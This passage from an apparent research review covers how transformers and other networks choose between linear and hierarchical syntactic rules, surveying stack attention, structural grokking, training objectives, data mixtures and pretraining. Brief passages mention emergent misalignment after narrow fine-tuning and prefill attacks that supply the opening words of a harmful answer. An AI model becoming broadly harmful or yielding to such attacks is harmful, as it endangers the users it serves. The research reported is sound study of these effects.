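*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers prefer rules based on word order more strongly than recurrent networks do. One might expect a weaker preference, because a transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in the text, through a series of layers, instead of carrying everything forward word by word. Petty and Frank compared transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, on four transformation tasks, with ten seeds per design, and stopped training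 when performance on the ambiguous validation data levelled off. On questions, the transformers' median first-word score was 0.03%, or about three correct auxiliaries in 10,000 sentences.

By 2021, the results seemed consistent. Every common type of ordinary network had chosen the linear rule on at least one task, and the only reliable exception had been given the correct parse trees.

### How a stack can represent nested structure

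DuSell and Cotterell tried to give networks a hierarchical bias without trees by adding a stack. A stack is a store in which a program can read only the top item, push a new item on top of it, or pop it off. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) traces the idea of adding stacks to networks back to 1991.

A stack suits sentences with clauses inside them. In "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", a program could push a note that "the newts" needs an auxiliary, then push a second note when "who" opens the relative clause. It would match "don't" to the second note and pop that note at the end of the clause. The first note would then be back on top when "do" arrives, so the program would pair "do" with the main clause, however long the relative clause was. *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) gives the formal version of this argument. Linguists can often describe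 syntax with context-free grammars, which allow phrases inside phrases to any depth, and a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a stack, can recognize exactly the languages that such grammars generate.

An ordinary stack can't be part of a trainable network, because training works by small adjustments and a program either pushes or does not. A differentiable stack performs every action partially, in proportion to weights that the network computes. DuSell and Chiang (2023), in *Stack Attention*, describe two types. The simpler one, the superposition stack, has three actions: push, pop and do nothing. Their weights add up to 1. Write Vₜ[i] for the i-th item from the top after step t. Each item is a vector, and

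Vₜ[i] = push × Vₜ₋₁[i − 1] + nothing × Vₜ₋₁[i] + pop × Vₜ₋₁[i + 1],

with the newly pushed item in place of Vₜ₋₁[0]. The network then reads Vₜ[1]. Suppose A is on top of B, the new item is C, and the weights are 0.7 for push, 0.1 for nothing and 0.2 for pop. The network reads 0.7C + 0.1A + 0.2B. A slightly higher weight for push would give it slightly more of C, so the usual training procedure can adjust the weights, and nobody has to tell the network when to push or pop.

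Some languages require a choice before the evidence for it is in. In strings like 0110, where the second half is the first half reversed, a machine should push digits up to the middle and then pop them, but it reaches the middle without knowing that it is there. The second type, the nondeterministic stack, deals with this by following all possible sequences of actions at once. It also tracks a small set of states and symbols, which can influence what happens next. In simplified form, the network reads

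r = Σ ψ(π)v(π) / Σ ψ(π),

where π is one sequence of actions, ψ(π) is the product of its weights and v(π) is the item it leaves on top. A network reading a sentence therefore doesn't have to commit itself to one analysis halfway through. The number of sequences grows exponentially, but an algorithm that reuses partial sums finds the total in time proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. As DuSell and Chiang show, the superposition stack is the special case with only one state and one symbol.

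A network trained with a stack may not use it as intended. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, found that recurrent networks with stacks could discover sensible stack-based strategies, but that more complex stack networks often found approximate solutions instead. Stack networks were also harder to train than LSTMs.

### What the stacks changed

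DuSell and Cotterell added both types of stack to a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer. In the transformer, the stack replaced ordinary attention in one or two of the five layers. They tried two because the network has to analyse the statement and then write a new sentence, and a separate stack might help with each task. All the networks had about 200,000 parameters, so the ones with stacks had no advantage in size. They ran each design five times.

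The recurrent networks mostly failed the ordinary test, with or without a stack. DuSell and Cotterell attribute this to the networks' lack of attention, which meant they had to compress the whole input into a state of fixed size. A stack helps little with this because the task involves copying, and a stack returns items in reverse order. The simple recurrent network without a stack did pass on passives, with 93%, but it moved the noun picked by the linear rule more often than the one picked by the hierarchical rule (15% against 6%).

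All the transformers passed. The table gives the average probability of the auxiliary, noun or verb form that the hierarchical rule predicts. It includes two tasks that DuSell and Cotterell report only in an appendix: a version of the question task with "have" as an auxiliary, and the original version of the tense task. Their main version of the tense task puts "do" or "does" before every verb.

| Task | No stack | One superposition | Two superposition | One nondeterministic | Two nondeterministic |
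|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 64.5% | 32.5% | 69.7% | 73.2% | 86.2% |
| English questions with "have" | 38.2% | 66.9% | 69.9% | 52.3% | 75.6% |
| German questions | 86.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| English passives | 52.6% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Tense with "do" | 14.5% | 37.0% | 12.8% | 47.6% | 16.7% |
| Original tense task | 8.6% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 10.1% |

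Adding a stack usually raised the score, but no design was best in every comparison, and a single superposition stack halved the score on English questions. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On English questions, for example, one nondeterministic stack raised the score by 9 percentage points, while scores without a stack had a standard deviation of 25 points.

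The improvement is clearest in whole questions. Adding one nondeterministic stack raised the average probability of the completely correct English question from 0.5% to 32%, and lowered the probability of the question the linear rule would produce from 11% to 2%. When the network with the stack started with the right auxiliary, it completed the question correctly about 43% of the time, so it had learned much more about forming questions than which word to front. However, the five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

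DuSell and Cotterell contrast the 32% with a typical 0% in earlier work. This contrast is fair for most networks without trees, but the LSTM with attention from 2018 averaged 13% on very similar data, and the tree network reached 69% when given correct trees.

The improvement also did not carry over to the other transformations. On German questions, the same design always chose the right auxiliary but gave the complete question a probability of only 0.4%. On passives, every transformer gave the complete hierarchical answer a probability that rounded to zero. On the tense task with "do", the design gave the complete correct sentence a probability of 42%, close to its verb score, but gave the linear rule's sentence 52%.

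The results on the original tense task are the hardest to reconcile with a general hierarchical bias. All five transformers gave the linear rule's verb a probability of about 90% or more. DuSell and Cotterell preferred the version with "do" because it has fewer verb forms to learn. But all five transformers got at least 98% of the original task's ordinary test sentences right, so unfamiliar verb forms can't explain their preference for the linear rule. The standard McCoy and colleagues applied in 2020 was a preference for the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense. The tree network meets that standard, but the stack transformers do not.

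### Whether this was the first success without trees

DuSell and Cotterell describe their networks as the first to "generalize in human-like fashion when trained only on surface forms", meaning strings of words without parse trees or meanings. The claim is too broad if taken literally. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already raised ordinary transformers' first-word score on the same question task from below 40% to almost 90% just by training them longer. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) obtained about 76% with ordinary next-word prediction, and some seeds reached 100%.

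DuSell and Cotterell cite both studies but count long training as a special condition, alongside parse trees and pretraining on large corpora. Longer training only repeats the same strings, so it is a different kind of help from parse trees, which add information the strings lack. DuSell and Cotterell's transformer without a stack also favoured the main auxiliary after ordinary training, as did the GRU with attention in 2018.

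The results support a narrower claim, that no earlier network in this line of work had assigned so much probability to complete, correct questions without trees, pretraining or prolonged training. But this is a record partly because few people measured it. Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, so their best networks may have done as well or better. "Human-like" also overstates the result, because the children in the Jabba experiment never produced the linear rule's question, while the transformer with one nondeterministic stack still assigned the linear rule's auxiliary a probability of 27%.

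A more basic problem for comparing architectures is that even transformers without stacks differ widely in their results. Petty and Frank's transformer scored 0.03% on English questions and DuSell and Cotterell's scored 64.5%, although both were trained from scratch on ambiguous data. DuSell and Cotterell's had more layers, and it also learned to predict the words of the statement, not only those of the answer. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the conflict between such results mainly to the difference in what the models learned to predict, which is a training choice rather than a feature of the architecture.

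## Varying the objective, the data mixture and the length of training

Experimenters can also keep the architecture fixed and vary the training. Such studies have found that the same transformer design can follow either rule, depending on how long it trains, which words it learns to predict, and which other sentences accompany the ambiguous examples.

### Training past the usual stopping point

Many experimenters stop training once validation performance levels off, as Petty and Frank did in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, because a network that has stopped improving usually has little left to learn. Murty and colleagues instead trained transformers for 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the 100,000 examples. The training loss, a measure of error on the training examples, was flat after about 10,000 steps, but the networks' answers on the generalization set kept changing long after that.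 Accuracy on questions rose from below 40% to almost 90% after the usual stopping point, and accuracy on the tense task rose from below 50% to almost 80%.

Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. "Grokking" is an older term for when a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In structural grokking, the network can already handle new sentences of familiar types, and it later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar types. An experimenter who uses validation accuracy to decide when to stop training therefore measures the rule the network learns first, which may not be the rule it would end up with.

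Generalization also depended on depth. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds for each, and counted the runs that eventually passed 80% on the generalization set. Most runs at intermediate depths did, but very shallow and very deep networks seldom or never did. Networks of every depth reached similar training losses, so poor fit to the training data does not explain the difference. Earlier studies had used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve, which may partly explain why they found a preference for linear rules.

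Murty and colleagues then looked for an internal property that would identify the successful depth. They tested two candidates from earlier work, the size of the parameters and how strongly the network concentrates its attention on a few words. Neither identified it, because both increased during training at every depth and were highest in the shallow networks, which never learned the hierarchical rule.

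A measure called tree-structuredness did better. If a network builds sentences out of phrases, its vector for "my yak" should be nearly the same whether it processes the phrase alone or inside a sentence. For a sentence S and a tree T, let d(S, T) be the total difference between these two vectors over all the phrases in T. An algorithm searches for the tree T* with the smallest total, and the sentence's score is

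average of d(S, T) over possible trees − d(S, T*).

The average score over many sentences was highest at the depth that generalized best, but the comparison covered only three depths per task, so it is weak evidence that the measure would predict how a new network would behave. The algorithm's trees were close to the grammatically correct ones at every depth, even in networks that did not learn the hierarchical rule. A network can apparently group words into the right phrases without using those phrases to choose an auxiliary. Similarly, many of the recurrent networks of 2018 encoded the main auxiliary but fronted the first one.

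### Which words the network learns to predict

An objective specifies which predictions count as errors during training. Murty and colleagues trained their networks to predict every word of the training string, including the statement, while Petty and Frank, and Mueller and colleagues, trained theirs to predict only the answer. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by training transformers with five objectives.

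| Objective | What the network predicts in the question task |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the statement and the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The words of the question, after a separate encoder has read the statement |
| Prefix language modelling | The words of the question, with one network handling both sentences |
| Classification | Only which of four auxiliaries comes first |
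| Cloze completion | The auxiliaries, which the experimenters have blanked out of the question |

The experiments used English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and a simpler agreement task, with five seeds each. Only language modelling did well on all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and close to 100% on German questions and passives. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense reinflection and prefix language modelling did well on passives, but both did much worse on the other tasks.

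Ahuja and colleagues also varied the depth, the width and the number of attention heads (units within a layer that each direct attention separately). Among the other objectives, prefix language modelling with a 12-layer network had the best average on English questions, at 60%. Three of its five random seeds produced networks that got every auxiliary right. On German questions and passives, some versions of prefix language modelling matched ordinary language modelling, so predicting the statement helps but isn't always necessary.

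The comparison between these two objectives is the most informative because the networks can be identical and read identical strings. The objectives differ only in whether errors on the statement's words count toward the training loss. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that when a network has to predict whole sentences, representing their structure may be simpler than learning a separate word-order rule for each dependency between words.

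The question data suggest a more specific mechanism. To predict "do" after "the newts who don't fly", a network has to make the auxiliary agree with a noun several words back. A network that has to predict only the second copy of this sentence can copy the auxiliary from the first without tracking this agreement. Language modelling would then make the network learn from indirect evidence that it can ignore under other objectives. This can't be the full explanation, because language modelling also did well on the passive task, where the statements are in the past tense and show no such agreement.

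### Both rules in one network

A network that switches from one rule to the other late in training might have replaced the first rule with the second, or it might have contained both for some time. To find out which, Ahuja and colleagues removed some of the attention heads from language models trained on the question task. They gave each head a gate and trained only the gates, with a penalty for every gate left open. At the end, each gate was fully open or fully closed. The original parameters stayed fixed, so any behaviour in the remaining subnetwork came from parts that the full network already had.

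They applied this to a network after 15,000 training steps, when it chose the main auxiliary in 30% of the generalization sentences. Training the gates on the ambiguous data removed about 80% of the heads and left a subnetwork that scored 23%. Training them on 1% of the generalization set left a subnetwork that scored 100%. Training them to predict the ambiguous data well and the generalization sentences badly left a subnetwork that scored 0% but still got every ordinary test question right, as the linear rule would.

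The search for each rule could itself have created the rule, so Ahuja and colleagues ran two controls. In networks with random parameters, all three search procedures produced subnetworks that scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four auxiliaries. The second control is more convincing because it used trained networks. When the training data included 10,000 added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the search for a linear subnetwork failed. This indicates that the search finds rules learned in training rather than creating them.

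With ambiguous data, both subnetworks persisted to the end of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. A high score therefore doesn't show that the linear rule is gone. For unexplained reasons, the search found neither subnetwork in networks with one attention head per layer, although these networks scored about 70%, more than those with four heads per layer.

### A Bayesian account of the preference

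To explain why language modelling leads to the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues compared the grammars that could have generated the training sentences. They scored each grammar G by its posterior probability given the data D, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(D | G) × P(G). The prior P(G) is higher for simpler grammars because it includes a factor of one half for each category the grammar uses, such as "noun phrase", and further factors for each rule. The likelihood P(D | G) is higher for grammars that give less probability to sentences that never occur in the data. They hypothesize that a transformer generalizes in line with the grammar that has the highest posterior.

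They tested this on the simple agreement task, in which a network continues "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". They wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar, which builds sentences strictly from left to right, for the linear rule. They compared these with two extreme grammars, one that lists every sentence type and one that lets any kind of word follow any other. A sentence type is a sequence of categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The large dataset has the 120 types that both main grammars can generate, and the small one has 12. The table gives natural logarithms, so higher (less negative) numbers are better and the posterior is the sum of the other two.

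| Grammar | Prior, large set | Likelihood, large set | Posterior, large set | Posterior, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The list fits the large set best. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is −120 × ln 120, or about −574. But it needs a separate rule for every type, which makes its prior extremely low. The linear grammar also fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needs 41 categories instead of 25. The hierarchical grammar therefore scores best overall because it is simpler. On the small set, the any-order grammar scores best.

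Transformers behaved as these posteriors predict. Those trained on the large set produced the hierarchical rule's verb nearly every time, while those trained on the small set produced it about half the time and so favored neither rule.

The match is encouraging, but it rests on one task and two datasets. It also depends partly on how Ahuja and colleagues wrote the grammars. When they used an algorithm to search for more compact versions, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the large set shrank from 229 to 67. A lead of 67 still amounts to odds of about 10²⁹ to one, and the hierarchical grammar stayed ahead of the linear one under all 49 versions of the prior they tried.

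A more serious difficulty is that the posterior depends only on the data, while the transformers' choices also depended on their depth. On the small set, two-layer transformers almost always followed the linear rule, and deeper ones had no preference between the rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) point out in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the account also doesn't explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule late in training, or why they never learn it with some seeds.

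### Which sentences favour which rule

Qin and colleagues looked for the answer in the training data. Some of the statements that the network only copies have a relative clause in the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". Linguists call this centre embedding, because the relative clause interrupts the main clause. In a right-branching sentence, such as "the newts do see my yak who does fly", the relative clause comes at the end.

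McCoy and colleagues had included the centre-embedded statements only to make such subjects familiar, but these statements determined which rule the network learned. Qin and colleagues kept all the question examples and changed only the copying examples, training 50 seeds on each version with the language modelling objective. When the copying examples were all right-branching, or when there were none, none of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. When the copying examples were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Every network got all the ordinary test questions right.

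Qin and colleagues propose that in a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes right after its subject noun, so the preceding word is enough to predict its form. In a centre-embedded sentence, other words that may be singular or plural come between the two, and a network predicts better if it tracks which noun belongs to which verb. Centre-embedded statements are only indirect evidence about the question rule, so a transformer's success on the original dataset shows that it can use this evidence, not that it would prefer the hierarchical rule without it.

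The tense task gave similar results. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences in the training data while keeping the total number fixed. When the share was 5%, models trained from most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most models chose the correct verb in both kinds of sentence.

Even very small changes to the data mixture had large effects. In the question task, replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks reliably learned the linear rule when 99% of the statements were right-branching and 1% were centre-embedded. When all the statements were right-branching, networks followed neither rule and scored around 25%, the level of random guessing. A few centre-embedded statements were apparently enough for a network to apply some rule to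 such sentences, but not enough for it to learn the hierarchical one.

### Why runs with the same data disagree

Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its total variation, the average change in the generalization score from one test to the next:

TV = (1/n) Σ |accuracyₜ − accuracyₜ₋₁|.

Over the 150 tests in a run, total variation would be about 0.7 percentage points for a network that climbed steadily from 0% to 100%, and 60 points for one that alternated between 20% and 80%.

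On the original question data, all the runs first went to 0%, meaning they followed the linear rule. Some then rose to 100%, while others swung up and down until training ended, although their training loss and ordinary test scores were stable. The runs that settled ended close to 100% or 0% whatever the mixture, but the mixture changed how many runs settled and on which rule.

An average over seeds can therefore differ from the score of every individual network. Ahuja and colleagues' 76% on English questions could come from a few failed runs among several perfect ones, or from runs that stopped while their scores were still swinging up and down. Murty and colleagues counted the runs that eventually passed 80%, but a run can pass 80% and then fall back. An experimenter has to plot each seed's score over the whole run to tell these cases apart.

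The variety of the sentences mattered separately from their type. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied the number of different syntax trees among them.

- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the networks did not learn a general rule. With a single tree, they fronted the main auxiliary in sentences whose structure resembled it and guessed in the others.
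- With 5 to 20 trees, scores swung widely during training.
- With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the linear rule, so variety leads a network to adopt a general rule but doesn't determine which one.

Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between sentences that favour different rules. They argue that without such competition, a network learns one rule straight away. Their account fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding that both rules coexist in a network trained on ambiguous data, and it explains the instability better than a preference for the simplest grammar does. But the outcome does not depend on the data alone, since the LSTMs of 2018 and 2020 were trained on similar centre-embedded statements and still mostly fronted the first auxiliary.

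Researchers may be able to tell which rule a network has learned without using the withheld sentences. Tian Qin and co-authors later predicted the rule from attention patterns on ordinary sentences. When they disabled the parts of the network that produced these patterns, they found that some of the patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. An attention pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without helping the network apply it.

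Training data can also pair sentences with information about their meaning, as children's experience does. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, found that transformers trained on both form and meaning favoured the hierarchical rule more than those trained on form alone. A description of a sentence's meaning has to include who did what to whom, so it contains some of the information in a parse tree. The result is therefore further evidence about what a transformer can learn from richer data, rather than about the bias it starts with.

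### Swings during the pretraining of large models

All these networks were small and trained on artificial sentences. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues looked for similar instability in two families of large language models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The developers of both have released their training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Wen and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same six tests, in which following a shallow pattern gives one answer and doing the actual task gives another.

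| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | After three sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3: 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Repeated answers | After several equations with the answer 83: −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Truth | After obvious truths and falsehoods: "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Flipped labels | After good reviews labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive": "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
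| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | After about 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler: the name of his doctor | None defined | Theo Morell |

The tests of successive answers, repeated answers and truth are small poverty-of-the-stimulus experiments in which the examples in the prompt are the ambiguous data. The learner is the checkpoint, whose parameters stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so its preference reflects everything it has learned in pretraining so far. The other tests work differently. The flipped-label test, for example, uses unambiguous examples and measures whether they override what the model learned earlier.

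Wen and colleagues found that checkpoints close together in training often behaved in opposite ways. On the successive-answers test with sums, the larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1% to the text the model had already processed. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping.

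The larger OLMo3 model also named Hitler correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions such as the doctor's name varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The persona test has only five questions per person, so a change in one answer can move the score by 20 points. The tests with sums have almost 500 questions, so their scores are less sensitive to any one answer.

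The results of fine-tuning were also unstable. In a test of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, the same data made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Wen and colleagues considered several less interesting explanations:

- *Noisy measurement.* Scores on ten standard datasets, including arithmetic problems and general knowledge, were stable over the same checkpoints.
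- *An all-or-nothing score.* A tiny change in probability can flip a model's top answer, but the difference between the probabilities of the two answers also swung widely.
- *Too little training.* The models had processed 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.
- *A change in the kind of text.* The training text was in random order throughout the period they studied.
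- *Jitter from individual training steps.* One extra step barely changed the answers, even when the step was unusually large. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

The check on individual steps shows that the swings build up over many steps, but it doesn't exclude a slower drift in the parameters.

Wen and colleagues' explanation is that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones, learned early, for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevail. In support, they continued training one OLMo3 checkpoint on text from stretches of the original run that had improved its score on the test with sums, and the score remained high. Text from stretches that had lowered the score kept it low, and randomly chosen text produced the usual swings. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters,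 although they call the experiment preliminary and it covered only one test. The role of capacity is less certain. Larger models gave the intended answer more often, but not when compared with models that had used the same amount of computation.

A checkpoint can follow the shallow pattern on one dataset and the intended task on another, so the results don't support the idea, suggested by the name "mode-hopping", that the whole model switches from one state to another. On the test with flipped labels, scores on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on reviews and on topic labels were almost unrelated. Ahuja and colleagues isolated the competing mechanisms inside small models, but Wen and colleagues did not do this in theirs. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* also points to local changes, since it found that models started to generalize at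 different times for different groups of training data.

The swings affected the results of later training. Wen and colleagues compared an OLMo3 checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, with one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint also held up better against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). It even did better than the final pretrained model. Wen and colleagues chose these checkpoints for their extreme scores, so the typical difference between checkpoints is probably smaller.

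### Whether simpler solutions generalize better

Many researchers expect networks to generalize well when they have found a simple solution. Wen and colleagues tested this on their checkpoints, which came from the same training run but generalized very differently. They computed several proxies for complexity, such as how many independent directions a layer's activity spreads over, and correlated each with the checkpoints' scores on 14 datasets.

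The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value, but Wen and colleagues had picked the layer with the strongest correlation for each proxy, and a random number treated the same way reached 0.4. The same proxy could also rise with generalization in one layer and fall with it in another, and even within a layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have high or low values.

In the first version of their work, posted in May 2026, Wen and colleagues described this as "falsifying the monolithic belief" that simpler solutions generalize better. In the September version, they claim only that no single proxy for complexity captures generalization, which is closer to what they tested. Their proxies measure activity and gradients (the directions in which training would change the parameters), and a network could carry out a simple rule in a complicated way. Ahuja and colleagues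 instead measured the length of the grammar needed to generate the training sentences, so the weak correlations don't refute their account. But the correlations do mean that an experimenter can't yet inspect a large model's activity, judge how simple its solution is, and infer which rule it will follow.

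## Testing what pretraining adds

Most language models in use have trained on billions of words before anyone fine-tunes them. When an experimenter fine-tunes such a model on ambiguous examples and tests it on a generalization set, the results reflect its pretraining as well as its architecture. To separate the two, the experimenter can also fine-tune a copy of the network that starts from random parameters.

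The main confound is that the pretraining text may contain direct evidence for the correct rule. The fine-tuning examples may not show which auxiliary to front, but web text includes questions like "Is the man who is tall in the room?" A model that fronts the right auxiliary may have a general preference for hierarchical rules, or it may have already learned this rule of English. Either would act as an inductive bias during fine-tuning, but only a general preference would help predict the model's behavior on other tasks.

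The most thorough remedy is to control the pretraining text. *Injecting structural hints* (2023), for example, describes models trained on a formal language with a single structural principle before any human language. If someone else pretrained the model, the experimenter has to look for a rule that ordinary text could not have taught.

### A rule that ordinary text does not teach

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, included such a rule in their tests of BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden words. They fine-tuned BERT to sort sentences into two classes, which in three of their four tasks were grammatical and ungrammatical. These three tasks covered questions, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that usually need a negation.

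In the fourth task, BERT had to detect whether the verb in a relative clause was in the past tense. Pretraining may teach a model which questions are grammatical, but ordinary text isn't sorted by the tense of embedded verbs. In training sentences such as "The critic who sang arias praised a lady", the embedded verb is also the first verb, so a linear rule based on the first verb fits too. In test sentences such as "The critic praised a lady who sings arias", the embedded verb is the second verb.

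Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each task, changing only the seed. They counted a minimal pair as correct only if BERT classified both sentences correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Task | Pairs classified by the hierarchical rule, over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Questions | Above 99% in every run |
| Tense of the embedded verb | Median above 99%, with two runs between 75% and 90% |
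| Reflexive pronouns | Median above 92%, with some runs near 50% |
| Negative polarity items | Median near 0%, with a maximum of 32% |

The high score on embedded tense is the best evidence that BERT had acquired something more general than a set of English rules. The result for negative polarity items is harder to interpret. Six of the 20 runs consistently sorted the test sentences by an unanticipated rule, which was whether "any" or a similar word came near the end. The end of these sentences is also part of the main clause, so the rule could be linear or hierarchical. People make mistakes here too, and can at first find sentences like "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" acceptable.

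Warstadt and Bowman calculated the chance that BERT would succeed by luck. If some surface rule has a one-in-four chance of imitating the hierarchical rule in each task, it will do so in at least three of four tasks about 5% of the time. The calculation assumes the one-in-four chance and treats the tasks as independent, although the same pretrained model performed all of them. The study also did not test a version of BERT without pretraining, so it could not show that pretraining was responsible for BERT's success.

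### The same networks with random parameters

Mueller and colleagues ran that control on questions and passives. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, which had trained on English, and their multilingual versions mT5 and mBART, all transformers that learn by repairing damaged text. They then replaced each model's parameters with random ones and fine-tuned it again, for up to 500 passes through the data instead of 10. The table shows how often each model moved the correct auxiliary or noun to the front in English.

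| Model | Questions, pretrained | Questions, random | Passives, pretrained | Passives, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 87% | 48% | 100% | 25% |
| mT5 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| BART | 96% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| mBART | 59% | 48% | 80% | 29% |

The difference is larger than it appears in the table, because the scores for pretrained models are averages over fine-tuning, while the scores for the randomly initialized network are the highest it reached. Even mBART passed 90% on questions at some points during fine-tuning. Pretraining contributed most of the hierarchical preference.

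The control is weaker evidence about these architectures' inductive biases without pretraining. The networks that started from random parameters followed neither rule consistently, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that 100,000 examples were too few for networks of this size. Their small single-layer networks did follow the linear rule. But all of these networks learned to predict only the answer, and Ahuja and colleagues also got poor results on questions with that objective. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hierarchical generalization requires pretraining.

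Mueller and colleagues also looked for direct evidence in mT5's pretraining text. They searched 118 million English sentences for statements next to the matching question and found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries. Both rules gave the right question in all 13. They estimated from the frequency of relative clauses in subjects that mT5's English text contained about two pairs that could distinguish the rules.

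This search shows that mT5 had almost no practice at turning such statements into questions, but direct evidence may still have been common, because a question on its own also counts. Mueller and colleagues estimate that mT5 trained on 3.8 billion English sentences. If the deciding questions were as rare in that text as in the speech to Nina that Legate and Yang counted, it would still contain about a million of them. A model could have learned from these what questions look like and then produced the more familiar form.

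Mueller and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, because the pretrained models often made grammatical errors, such as copying the main auxiliary to the front without removing the original. Their German results are more persuasive. They fine-tuned mT5 to form English passives and to copy German sentences unchanged, then tested it on German passives. It moved the correct noun phrase to the front but otherwise followed the English steps, and even inserted English words, as in "Meinen Kater bei ihrem Molch was verwirrten by die Esel." This doesn't resemble ordinary German or English text, so familiarity can't explain it. The model seems to have learned a series of steps that apply to parts of a sentence, including its object.

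### Representing a feature and preferring it

Pretraining might give a model the features that a hierarchical rule needs, such as "main verb", or it might teach the model to rely on such features when a simpler feature would also fit the data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated these effects with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). It uses nine features, each of which a sentence either has or lacks.

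| Type | Feature | Question about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? |
| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
| Surface | Orthography | Does it have capitals like a title? |
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
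| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it like "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? |

"Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep" look alike, but "eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes the possibility that she will sleep. A model needs some knowledge of grammar to tell the two sentences apart.

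Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. In the training data for a task, every sentence has both features or neither, and the model learns to label the sentences 1 or 0. The table shows the task that pairs the form of the main verb with the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
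| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

The test sentences have a different structure from the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a familiar template. Tasks that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, also use different words in training and testing.

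The linguistic bias score measures how well the model's answers match the linguistic feature on the test sentences. It is the Matthews correlation,

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

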